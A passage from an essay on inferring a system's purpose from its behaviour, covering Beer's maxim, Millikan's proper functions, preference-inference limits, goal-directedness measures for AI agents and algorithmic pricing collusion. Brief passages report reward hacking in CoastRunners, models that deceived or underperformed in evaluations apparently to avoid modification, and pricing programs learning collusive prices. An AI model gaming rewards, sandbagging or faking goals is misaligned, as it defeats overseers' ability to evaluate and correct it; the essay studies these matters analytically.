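| Card fraud | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Warehouse theft | Continues | Continues | Stops |

If the force has only foot patrols, card fraud and warehouse theft continue. Doubling the patrols won't help, because it adds no new kind of response. If the force also learns to trace payments, only warehouse theft continues. To stop all three crimes, it needs a third response, and it has to recognize which crime it is facing. If foot patrols also stopped warehouse theft, two responses would be enough. The force therefore needs enough kinds of response to cover every crime, but one response may cover several.

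Beer gives psychiatry as an example. It has a vast number of names for mental illnesses, since perhaps no two patients ever had exactly the same symptoms, but only a handful of treatments. More precise names don't help to manage an illness if they all lead to the same few treatments. Similarly, excellent statistics on card fraud wouldn't help a police force manage it if the force could only send foot patrols.

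Beer said that police persistently fail to suppress crime because their procedures lack the requisite variety, meaning that they allow too few responses. He assumed the procedures were meant to suppress crime and thought people could redesign them to do it better. Some people who quote his maxim conclude instead that the police want crime. If Beer had applied the maxim strictly, he would have had to say that there was no point in calling the suppression of crime the purpose of the procedures.

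His explanation is still a hypothesis. He didn't count the kinds of crime or the responses to them, and it isn't obvious how anyone would. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, suggests that applications of the law to human institutions are "more art than science". But an observer can test a particular case. If card fraud falls after a city gives its police a team that traces payments, a missing response probably explains at least part of the earlier failure. If the police turn down a free team that would clearly work, their refusal is evidence of another aim, as the benefits office's refusal of a cheap fix was.

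### Opponents

A system with plenty of money and many possible responses can still fail because of an opponent. Ukraine and Russia each want to win their war, but they can't both win. A long stalemate is consistent with both armies trying as hard as they can. Alexander jokes that a literal reader of the maxim could prove that half the world's armies exist to lose wars, because each war that ends in victory has one loser.

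Opponents also learn, unlike the tumors that hospitals treat. A thief who finds guards at the warehouse may rob the delivery van instead. Each new response may therefore require another, so a police force can keep improving without reducing crime. One way to check whether opposition explains a failure is to see what happens when the opponent leaves. An army that wants territory will advance if the enemy withdraws. If it stays in its trenches, it may have another aim, or it may suspect a trap.

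Alexander's counterexample to the negative reading is Iran's intelligence service, which also has an opponent. He imagines two people trying to predict what the service will do, only one of whom is allowed to assume that its purpose is to keep Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear program. That person will expect the service to interview security staff and try to intercept Israeli communications, while the other will still be considering whether it might take up gardening or ballet. Alexander concludes that the purpose is worth stating even though the service usually fails to achieve it.

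This is a good argument against banning the hypothesis. An aim can help predict what a system will attempt, even when it is a poor guide to what the system will achieve. But Alexander makes the comparison easy by giving the second person no hypothesis. A cynic might say that the service's real purpose is to protect its budget by looking busy, and would also predict interviews and interceptions. To choose between the two explanations, an observer would need cases where their predictions differ. For example, a service that only wanted to look busy would have little reason to take precautions that its funders would never hear about, or to report a spy whose discovery would embarrass its director.

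### Malfunctions

Suppose a can opener can't open cans. This alone doesn't show that it is broken, because a spoon can't open cans either. To call the can opener broken, people need a standard for what it should do, and that standard has to come from something other than its present behavior.

Cummins defines a part's function as its contribution to a capacity the observer wants to explain. This account doesn't provide such a standard, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Cummins explicitly rejects the demand for one. On his account, a heart that can't circulate enough blood because it has a hole lacks the function of circulating blood.

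The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) bases the standard on a thing's history. Like Wright, Millikan connects a thing's function with the reason it exists, but she says that reason lies in the past. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and exists partly because they did. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and pass on the genes for hearts. Pumping is therefore the proper function of every heart descended from them, including a diseased heart that can't pump.

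A thing can have a function that most things of its kind fail to perform. Millikan points out that mating displays are for attracting mates, even if most of them fail. A few past successes can be enough if they explain why animals still make the display. A display can therefore fail nearly every time without losing its function, which directly challenges Beer's sentence. But there must have been some successes, because attracting mates couldn't explain why the display spread if no display had ever attracted a mate.

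On Millikan's account, a manufactured thing can have a function even if it has never worked, because the function can come from its maker's purpose. She mentions a train brake that Christopher Robin made in the Winnie-the-Pooh stories, which he calls a very good brake although "it hasn't worked yet". She finds it funny that he calls it very good, but sees nothing odd in calling it a brake.

Millikan's account also helps to separate a malfunction from a constraint. *Biofunctions* (2021) gives the example of a deaf ear, which is malformed but keeps its function. Other things are normal but fail because they lack conditions that helped their ancestors succeed, as when a healthy lung can't take in oxygen under water. Only the ear needs treatment, because the lung's owner can solve the problem by getting out of the water.

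Millikan's argument also exposes a weakness in judging purpose by present responses, the method used by Rosenblueth and colleagues and in the intervention test. A mouse will run from a cat, but not if it is under water or has just eaten cyanide. An observer has to say that the mouse runs "under normal conditions", and its present behavior doesn't show which conditions are normal. Millikan argues that they can't be the average conditions for mice. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of space, where the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode. She concludes that normal conditions have to be something like those in which running away helped earlier mice survive.

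#### The accidental double

The best-known objection to historical accounts is an imaginary case that Millikan herself describes. Scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart pumps blood as well as the original's, but it resembles earlier hearts only by chance and wasn't copied from them, so on her account it has no proper function. Many people find this absurd because the two hearts are physically identical.

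Millikan compares the double's heart with fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In the real world, she argues, nothing as complicated as a heart appears without the right kind of history. What a thing can do now is good evidence of its purpose, as red litmus paper is good evidence of an acid, but it isn't what gives the thing that purpose. This reply is reasonable if the question is what makes real hearts defective, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that a double who went blind would have something wrong with its eyes.

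A more practical objection is that the relevant history may be lost or unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and then because they were good for flying. Critics say historical accounts are untestable and too vague about when a trait gains or loses a function. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested counting only recent history, but many critics remain unconvinced.

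### History in organizations and trained models

An organization may have one function because of why it was designed and another because of why it survived. A law may say that a benefits office exists to decide claims promptly. On Millikan's account, the office can derive this function from the intentions of the people who created it. But its procedures may have survived for other reasons. Suppose successive ministers compared a slow paper form with a faster online one and kept the paper form each time because it saved money. Saving money would then explain why the form is still in use, even if its author only wanted to record people's addresses. Whether the office's delays count as a malfunction can depend on whether an observer judges them by the law or by the ministers' reasons for keeping the form.

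Minutes and budgets can sometimes show why people kept a procedure. They may also show that nobody considered an alternative. For Millikan, a trait has a proper function only if it was selected over actual competitors because of its effects, which rules out Boorse's leaking hose. This condition would also rule out the confusing complaint form if the office had never compared it with a clearer one. But if the office tried several forms and dropped each one that brought in complaints, stopping complaints could be the surviving form's proper function even if nobody had that motive.

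For a trained AI model, training is the closest thing to an evolutionary history. A training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers and tends to keep changes that improve its score. Similarly, an immune system can develop new antibodies within a single lifetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Justin Garson holds that some things can gain a function by outlasting their rivals within one organism, even if they never reproduce. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that Millikan's theory already covers such cases, because new traits can derive functions from the older mechanisms that produce them. On either view, what happened during training could help determine what a learned behavior is for.

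A program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trying to get a high score. Its designers wanted it to race, but it exploited a bug that let it score by crashing around in circles instead of finishing the course. The circling was a failure by the designers' standard, but it was what the training had rewarded. A designer who mistook it for a simple breakdown might look for the fault in the steering instead of the scoring.

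A training history can also leave the function unclear. Suppose a program is trained to escape mazes whose exit is always in the top right corner. Going to the exit and going to that corner earn the same score, so the training record doesn't show which one the program learned to do. Moving the exit would show which one it does now.

### Wanting and doing badly

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot work out from an agent's behavior alone both what it wants and how well it pursues it.

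They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function, *R*, gives a score to every action in every situation, and so represents what the agent wants. A planner, *p*, turns those wants into a policy, π, which is what the agent does in each situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. The difficulty is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name them. A simple example uses the cancer hospital:

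| What the hospital wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cures | It picks the treatment that serves its wish best. | It operates. |
| Deaths | It picks the treatment that serves its wish worst. | It operates. |

The two hospitals behave identically with every patient. In general, an observer can reverse an agent's wants to −*R* and replace its planner with −*p*, which acts against the wants it is given. The two minus signs cancel, so the policy stays the same.

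More experiments don't solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The intervention test can show that a boiler restores a room's warmth, but it can't rule out that the boiler aims to make the room cold and always chooses the worst way to do it. Alexander's prediction contest has the same limit. An Iranian service that wanted Israeli spies, and always chose the worst way to get them, would interview its security staff just as a service trying to keep spies out would.

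Most people would dismiss the second row of the table as needlessly complicated. This is an appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the perverse hospital is about as simple as the ordinary one, because it takes only a few extra instructions to reverse the wants and the planner. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which a favorite explanation takes a single character.)

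Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy. In another, it wants to do exactly what it does, so every action it takes scores one and every other action scores zero. This second explanation amounts to the identity reading of the maxim in mathematical form. It fits any behavior, so no agent can fail by it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person is longer because it has to record how strong each of the person's biases is, though they call this a conjecture.

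They also consider some ways around the result. One is to count a program's running time as well as its length, but that doesn't rule out simple absurd explanations. Another is to require the planner and the wants to be about equally complicated. This excludes the absurd explanations above, but others could divide the complexity more evenly. It wouldn't exclude the perverse hospital either, because reversing both parts leaves each about as complicated as before.

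#### The assumptions people add

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people should give up on telling aims from failures. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", such as the assumption that a person who repeatedly does something badly would usually rather do it well.

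Beer's sentence about consistent failure can serve as an assumption of this kind, namely that a system is competent enough to achieve its aims at least some of the time. This may be reasonable for a bakery that has sold bread for thirty years, but much less so for an intelligence service with a skilled opponent. Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices make a stronger assumption, that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is often an acceptable approximation, but warn that someone can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail.

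Alexander describes a student who writes every term paper the night before and gets terrible grades. Some self-help gurus would say that the student secretly wants to fail, perhaps to rebel against a strict father. Alexander thinks the more likely cause is usually hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to greatly overweight whatever comes soonest. He therefore attributes the behavior to a flaw in the student's planner, the process that turns wants into actions, rather than to a hidden want. He can support this with evidence about how people in general make decisions, which the student's behavior alone doesn't provide.

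Some researchers build particular biases into their models and then infer a person's wants and biases together. This works only as well as their list of biases. Another method, from a paper submitted to a 2019 conference, starts by assuming that the agent is nearly rational, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit the agent's systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method "a promising first try". It doesn't refute their theorem, because near-rationality is itself an assumption, but it suggests that a fairly weak assumption may be enough to make progress.

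Looking inside the agent may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and one unlikely pair of cards would beat her. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand.

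If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below one half. But a label in code can be as misleading as a mission statement, so reading the code settles the matter only if the number labeled as her chance of winning really is that.

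## Measuring the goals of AI agents from their behavior

An observer can run an AI agent thousands of times, change its surroundings between runs and record every choice it makes. Nobody can do this with a railway or a benefits office. Researchers have used this to develop formulas for inferring an agent's purpose from its behavior. The formulas still rest on assumptions, because behavior alone can't reveal both an agent's goal and how well the agent pursues it. But anyone who uses a formula has to name the goal and the system, which people who quote the maxim often don't do.

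### Predicting choices from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. The paper compares two predictions of what an agent will do. One assumes that the agent is pursuing a certain goal, and the other that it chooses among its options at random. The agent's score is how much more accurate the first prediction is than the second.

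Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell which, and it moves one way. To predict its moves from the goal "get the cheese", an observer has to assume something about its competence, since a clumsy mouse may want cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible rate of success. For each rate, they take the most random behavior that would achieve it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its success. The prediction that fits best sets the score:

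score = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

In this formula, *d* is a decision, *s* is what the agent knows when it decides, and *n* is the number of options. The goal-based prediction *m* gives the agent's actual decision the probability *m*(*d* | *s*), while random choice gives it 1/*n*. The observer takes the difference between the natural logarithms of these two probabilities, adds up the differences over all the agent's decisions (Σ), averages the total over many runs (E) and keeps the highest result that any *m* achieves. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Predicting a fair coin flip with certainty would score ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

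Suppose an agent picks one of two options 90% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that option a probability of 0.9, so the score per choice is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = 0.37 nats

An agent that chose by flipping a coin would score 0, one that picked the option 80% of the time would score 0.19, and one that always picked it would score 0.69.

The score measures evidence, which adds up over repeated choices. Ten choices at 0.37 nats each give 3.7 nats, and *e* to the power 3.7 is about 40. A record of nine choices for the option and one against it is thus about 40 times as likely from an agent that chooses the option 90% of the time as from one that flips a coin. The score compares a goal only with coin-flipping, so another goal that predicts the same choices would score just as well.

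#### Reliable failure

An agent that reliably does the opposite of a goal gets the same score as one that reliably achieves it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score reflects how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident. They add that the score could be made negative for any agent that does worse than chance. An agent that picked the desired option 10% of the time would then score −0.37 instead of 0.37.

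The unsigned version makes some sense. A student who gets every answer wrong on a long true-or-false test almost certainly knows the right answers. Despite Beer's sentence about consistent failure, failing more often than chance would explain is good evidence that a system is responding to the goal in some way. The drawback is that the unsigned version gives a hospital the same score for curing patients as for killing them.

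#### Easy goals and invented goals

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated grid, where an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score on the measure fell toward zero. When they enlarged the target area, the score of a perfect agent fell too, because more ways of moving would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of an aim.

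A program also searched for whichever goal best predicted the agent's moves. That goal's score stayed high with the larger target area. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so the goal of reaching just those squares predicted its route better than its actual goal did. A goal can therefore score high even if it is narrower than the agent's real one.

Every predictable agent would get the maximum score for the trivial goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern the agent's effects, not its actions. They note that scoring a language model for the goal of producing the text it produces would not be very insightful. Conversely, an agent may score low only because nobody measured the goal it was pursuing.

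### Changing what an action does

The score depends on how an agent behaves in its actual surroundings. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently.

They contrast an agent with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. But if an observer treated the rock's size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which would block the pipe, the formula of MacDermott and colleagues would give the rock the maximum score, ln 10 (about 2.3) nats.

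Kenton and colleagues also use a mouse, but put it on ice. It moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, trying to go left becomes the better choice, with a 0.70 probability of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice, while one that simply likes to set off to the right will keep trying to go right.

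This requirement is stricter than the intervention test, which a thermostat passes when someone opens a window. The thermostat fails the stricter requirement because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. They treat most trained AI systems the same way. After training ends, a system that can no longer learn won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different system if the actions had had those effects during training.

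This changes where an observer draws the system's boundary. Some of what looks like an agent's own aim may exist only in the agent and its training together.

MacDermott and colleagues, who built on this work, object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that the answer depends on which parts of the situation the modeler labels as changeable rules. They describe the method as theoretical and their own as easier to apply. A goal that predicts behavior only in familiar surroundings may be spurious, and they concede that the earlier method's main advantage is that changing the surroundings could expose this. They suggest combining the two approaches by computing their score under such changes.

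### Language models that could do better

An agent can get a low score because it lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort. (Tom Everitt is also an author of both earlier papers.) They define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use the abilities it has toward a goal it has been given:

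goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, even if they were poor. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse.

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two simulated blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, with a random error of about 10% in each measurement. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimeters on average. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17 centimeters but actually averages 16. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5.

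Everitt and colleagues gave a model each part of the job separately to find out how well its abilities would let it do the whole job. For example, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it always measured that well. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height or carry out a plan despite random disruptions. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

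Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

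These results can show that a model failed at a task it was able to do, but not what it was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, an aim that would compete with careful measuring. They measured only the goal given in the instructions. All the models they tested now have successors, which may behave differently.

Success is also ambiguous evidence of an agent's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of good aims as AI systems grow more capable. A system with the wrong aims may still be helpful because being helpful serves those aims. Some models have behaved deceptively or underperformed in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification. An evaluator who looks only at results could give a system a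 high score for a goal it is only pretending to have.

#### Whether goals are there to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of a system's goals from its behavior is objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and an observer can always describe its goal in finer detail. They conclude that a score measures how well a model of behavior fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. This is close to Beer's view that observers impute purposes to systems.

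The argument about detail is right, but it is less of a problem for measuring goals than the paper suggests, because further tests can rule out some of the descriptions, as they could for the car that followed a man. Some descriptions will always remain, so a claim about an agent's goal should be no more detailed than the tests support.

Examining an agent's internals may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They infer that many different arrangements of numbers can serve the same goal. They grant that the program may have been unsuited to the job, and a method that examined the networks while they were running might have done better.

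Their most useful objection for groups of agents involves two mice. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on its guess about the other's reasoning, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. MacDermott and colleagues' formula assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it.

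### Two agents that always match

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose left or right. Each chooses left half the time, in no obvious pattern, but their choices always match.

An observer who scores them separately finds nothing. For either agent, the goal "go left" predicts its choices no better than a coin would, so each scores 0. The observer can also treat the pair as one system with four options: both left, both right, and the two ways of splitting up. Random choice gives each option a probability of 1/4. The goal "match" gives both left and both right a probability of 1/2, so the pair scores

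ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats per round

A comparison with two other pairs shows what the joint score adds.

| Pair | Each agent's own score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Both always go left | 0.69 for "go left" | 1.39 for "both go left" |
| Each goes left half the time, and they always match | 0 for "go left" | 0.69 for "match" |
| Each flips its own coin | 0 for "go left" | 0 for "match" |

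The joint score of the pair that always goes left is the sum of the agents' separate scores. The matching pair's joint score comes entirely from the relation between the agents, so an observer who studied them one at a time would miss it.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, since two independent coins match ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. But the pair may still have no aim of matching. Both agents could be simple programs that respond to the same coin flip before each round, going left on heads and right on tails. Neither program would contain anything about the other, yet they would produce the same record and the same joint score of 0.69. So would a pair in which one agent chooses at random and the other copies it, though only the copier would do anything to bring about the match.

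The observer has to interfere to tell these cases apart. If the observer gives each program its own coin, the matching stops and neither program does anything to restore it. If the observer forces the copied agent to go left, the copier also goes left, but forcing the copier doesn't change what the copied agent does.

To apply the test of Kenton and colleagues, the observer could pay the agents for matching, then pay them for choosing different sides instead, and let them see the results. Agents whose goal was to earn the payments would learn to choose different sides, while programs that only followed the coin would keep matching.

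Even two agents that adapt may not share an aim. Each may want only its own payment, which depends on what the other does. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can't count agents that share a measure of success, because it assumes that separate agents have separate measures. In their example of a human and a robot with the same measure, it wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent.

A group can also have a goal that none of its members has. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in which one program, the critic, forecasts the reward for each possible action, and another, the actor, takes the action with the best forecast. The critic tries only to forecast accurately, and the actor tries only to follow the forecasts. Yet together they seek high rewards, and an observer who treats them as one system will find a single agent with that goal. The joint behavior in this case does reflect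 a goal, because the combined system would choose other actions if those began to bring higher rewards.

### Coordination among language models

Experiments with groups of language models face the same difficulty as the matching pair, because the models often receive the same information. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game to study when such a group is more than a collection of individuals. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the design and results. Ten agents guessed without knowing how many others there were or what the others had guessed. They learned only whether the group as a whole had guessed too high or too low.

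Every agent in the group therefore received the same signal, like the coin in the earlier example. If all ten lowered their guesses after hearing "too high", that would not be evidence that they were taking one another into account.

Riedl used information decomposition, a statistical method that separates the kinds of information several sources provide about something. Redundancy is information that each source provides on its own. If two agents always make the same choice, for instance, observing either one is enough to know what both chose. Synergy is information that the sources provide only in combination. If two agents flip separate coins, an observer needs both results to know whether they matched.

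The coin example also shows that synergy doesn't require cooperation, since the two agents have nothing to do with each other. A researcher who finds synergy in a group and calls it teamwork makes a mistake similar to that of an observer who treats every match as a goal.

Riedl therefore compared groups randomly assigned to three conditions. The Plain groups, which served as the control, just played the game. Riedl gave agents different identities in the Persona condition and told them to think about the other agents in the ToM ("theory of mind") condition. The Plain groups showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment between agents. Agents in the Persona and ToM groups took on distinct, complementary roles linked to their identities.

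All the groups received the same kind of feedback, so that shared signal can't by itself explain why they differed. Random assignment makes the instructions the most likely cause. The control groups had plenty of synergy, which means synergy doesn't prove coordination.

Synergy and redundancy in combination predicted whether a group succeeded (β = 0.24, *p* = 0.014), but neither did alone. An invented version of the game suggests why. Ten agents must make their guesses add up to 500, and each starts at 60, for a total of 600. If every agent lowers its guess by 20, the total falls to 400, and if every agent then raises it by 20, the total returns to 600. The group agrees on the direction but keeps overshooting. If only five agents lower their initial guesses by 20 and the rest stay at 60, the total is 500. The agents need to respond to the same target, which gives redundancy, but in different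 ways, which gives synergy.

The *p*-value means that a link at least this strong would turn up about 1.4% of the time if no link existed. The analysis also examined synergy and redundancy separately, so the result should be repeated with new groups. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* also suggests that the instruction to think about others moves a group from a chaotic state into a stable one, as turning a dial might, but three conditions are too few to show such a transition.

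Riedl's experiments are better evidence about how a group of agents coordinates than about its goals, because the experimenter set the target of the game they played. The agents added a division of labor, but even that depended on their instructions.

### Functional agency

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines functional agency in a way that can apply to a whole group. Under this definition, adapted from Kenton and colleagues, a system has functional agency if it can generate actions toward an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt in a way that maintains or improves its performance when that relationship changes.

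The definition requires a system to choose its own means, but not its own objective. Systems can meet it to different degrees, and human beings rank highest. Like Kenton and colleagues' definition, it excludes thermostats and anything that achieves a result purely by accident.

The record of the two matching agents isn't enough to show whether they qualify. The answer depends on how they produce the matches.

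| Condition | Two programs that follow the same coin | Two agents that learn from payments for matching |
|---|---|---|
| Actions toward an objective | They respond to the coin but pursue nothing. | They make choices that have paid well. |
| A model of outcomes | They have none. | They keep track of which choices led to payment. |
| Adaptation | They go on matching when matching stops paying. | They learn to choose different sides. |

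An observer can test adaptation from outside by changing the payments. It is harder to check whether a system has a model of outcomes, because this condition concerns what the system can represent. Two agents might stop matching because they have learned how the payments work, or because a fixed rule makes them try something else after every loss. The observer could tell which by changing the payments in several ways, including some that would make the fixed rule fail.

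The table doesn't show whether functional agency belongs to the pair or to each agent. Miehling and colleagues think a system can have a kind of collective agency that arises from interactions among much simpler agents. Suppose one agent sees the payments but can't change its choice, while the other can change its choice but never sees the payments. Neither can adapt the pair's choices to new payments alone, but the pair can adapt if the first agent can send messages to the second. An observer could test this by cutting off the messages and changing the payments again. If the pair then failed to adjust, its ability to adapt would have depended on the messages.

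## Pricing algorithms that arrive at high prices

Suppose two competing sellers each use a program to set prices, with instructions to maximize that seller's own profit. In many simulated markets, both programs end up charging well above the competitive price, although nobody told them to cooperate and they can't send each other messages. Someone applying the maxim would say the pair's purpose is to keep prices high.

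Researchers can check this conclusion with an intervention test. For the simpler programs, they can also read every learned rule.

### A market with two programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most later work starts from. Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both firms set their prices at the same time, and customers buy one of the products or neither. The competitive price is about 1.47. If the firms met only once, each would do best to charge this price, given that the other did the same. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

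The programs use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the firms might have charged in the previous period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it can charge now. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. A cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program corrects only the cell it has just used:

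new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next row)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If a cell holds 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best value in the next row is 6, then the cell's new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15.

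To fill in the table, the program also has to try prices that look bad. It starts by choosing every price at random, then does so less and less often. In the main experiment, it chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit index:

profit index = (achieved profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

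A score of 0% means the firms earn only what they would under competition, and a score of 100% means they earn as much as a monopolist. In this market each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.338 at the monopoly price, so a profit of 0.32 gives a score of about 85%, which was the average in the main experiment. With other learning speeds and rates of exploration, the average ranged from 70% to 90%.

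| Setting | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Two firms with 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms that give little weight to future profit (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) point out in *Artificial Collusion* that most of the 15 prices lie above the competitive one, so two firms that priced at random would earn about 0.28 each. That would give them a score of about 50% on the index without any coordination. The index also covers only profits earned after the programs' behavior has settled, which typically takes hundreds of thousands of periods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) mentions a market where prices change every hour on average. At that rate, a million periods would last about 114 years.

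### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone don't show that anything is keeping them high, so Calvano and colleagues waited until the prices set by a pair of programs had settled, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. Both programs then followed their own tables again.

In the next period the other program cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped its price to about 1.54. The two prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price gained for one period but lost more in the price war that followed, so its total profit fell by 3–4% on average. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

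Calvano and colleagues call the price war a punishment and conclude that the programs have learned to collude. On their account, each program keeps its price high because a cut would cost it money. Even if this is right, the high price is only a means to each program's own profit, and explaining it doesn't require attributing a separate aim to the pair.

Two other results support their account. Programs that gave little weight to the future priced almost competitively, as expected if later losses deter price cuts. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't respond to a cut, also earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Removing the memory is like covering the bar of light that Powers's subject was holding steady. But it also shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, so the program gets far more practice with each cell. The lower profits might come from better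 learning rather than the lack of punishment.

### High prices without punishment

A program that hasn't tried enough prices may simply be wrong about what it would earn by charging less. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that buy, store and sell a good, as the operator of a large battery does with electricity. These programs also made decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin show that trying too few options could be the cause.

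The learning procedure also affects prices. A standard Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by John Asker and others in which programs also took account of what other prices would have earned, and prices fell to the competitive level.

den Boer and colleagues also constructed two programs that produce the same pattern after a forced cut without being in a collusive equilibrium. Each has only a high price and a low price.

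| Prices in the last period | Program A charges | Program B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If an observer forces A to charge the low price once, both programs charge it in the next period and then return to the high price. A loses money overall if it gives enough weight to future profits, so B seems to have punished it. But if B charged the low price forever, A would never respond, and B would earn about 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. Nothing deters B from cutting its price, and it keeps the price high only because that is the action in its table. An observer who had forced B to cut its price instead would have discovered this.

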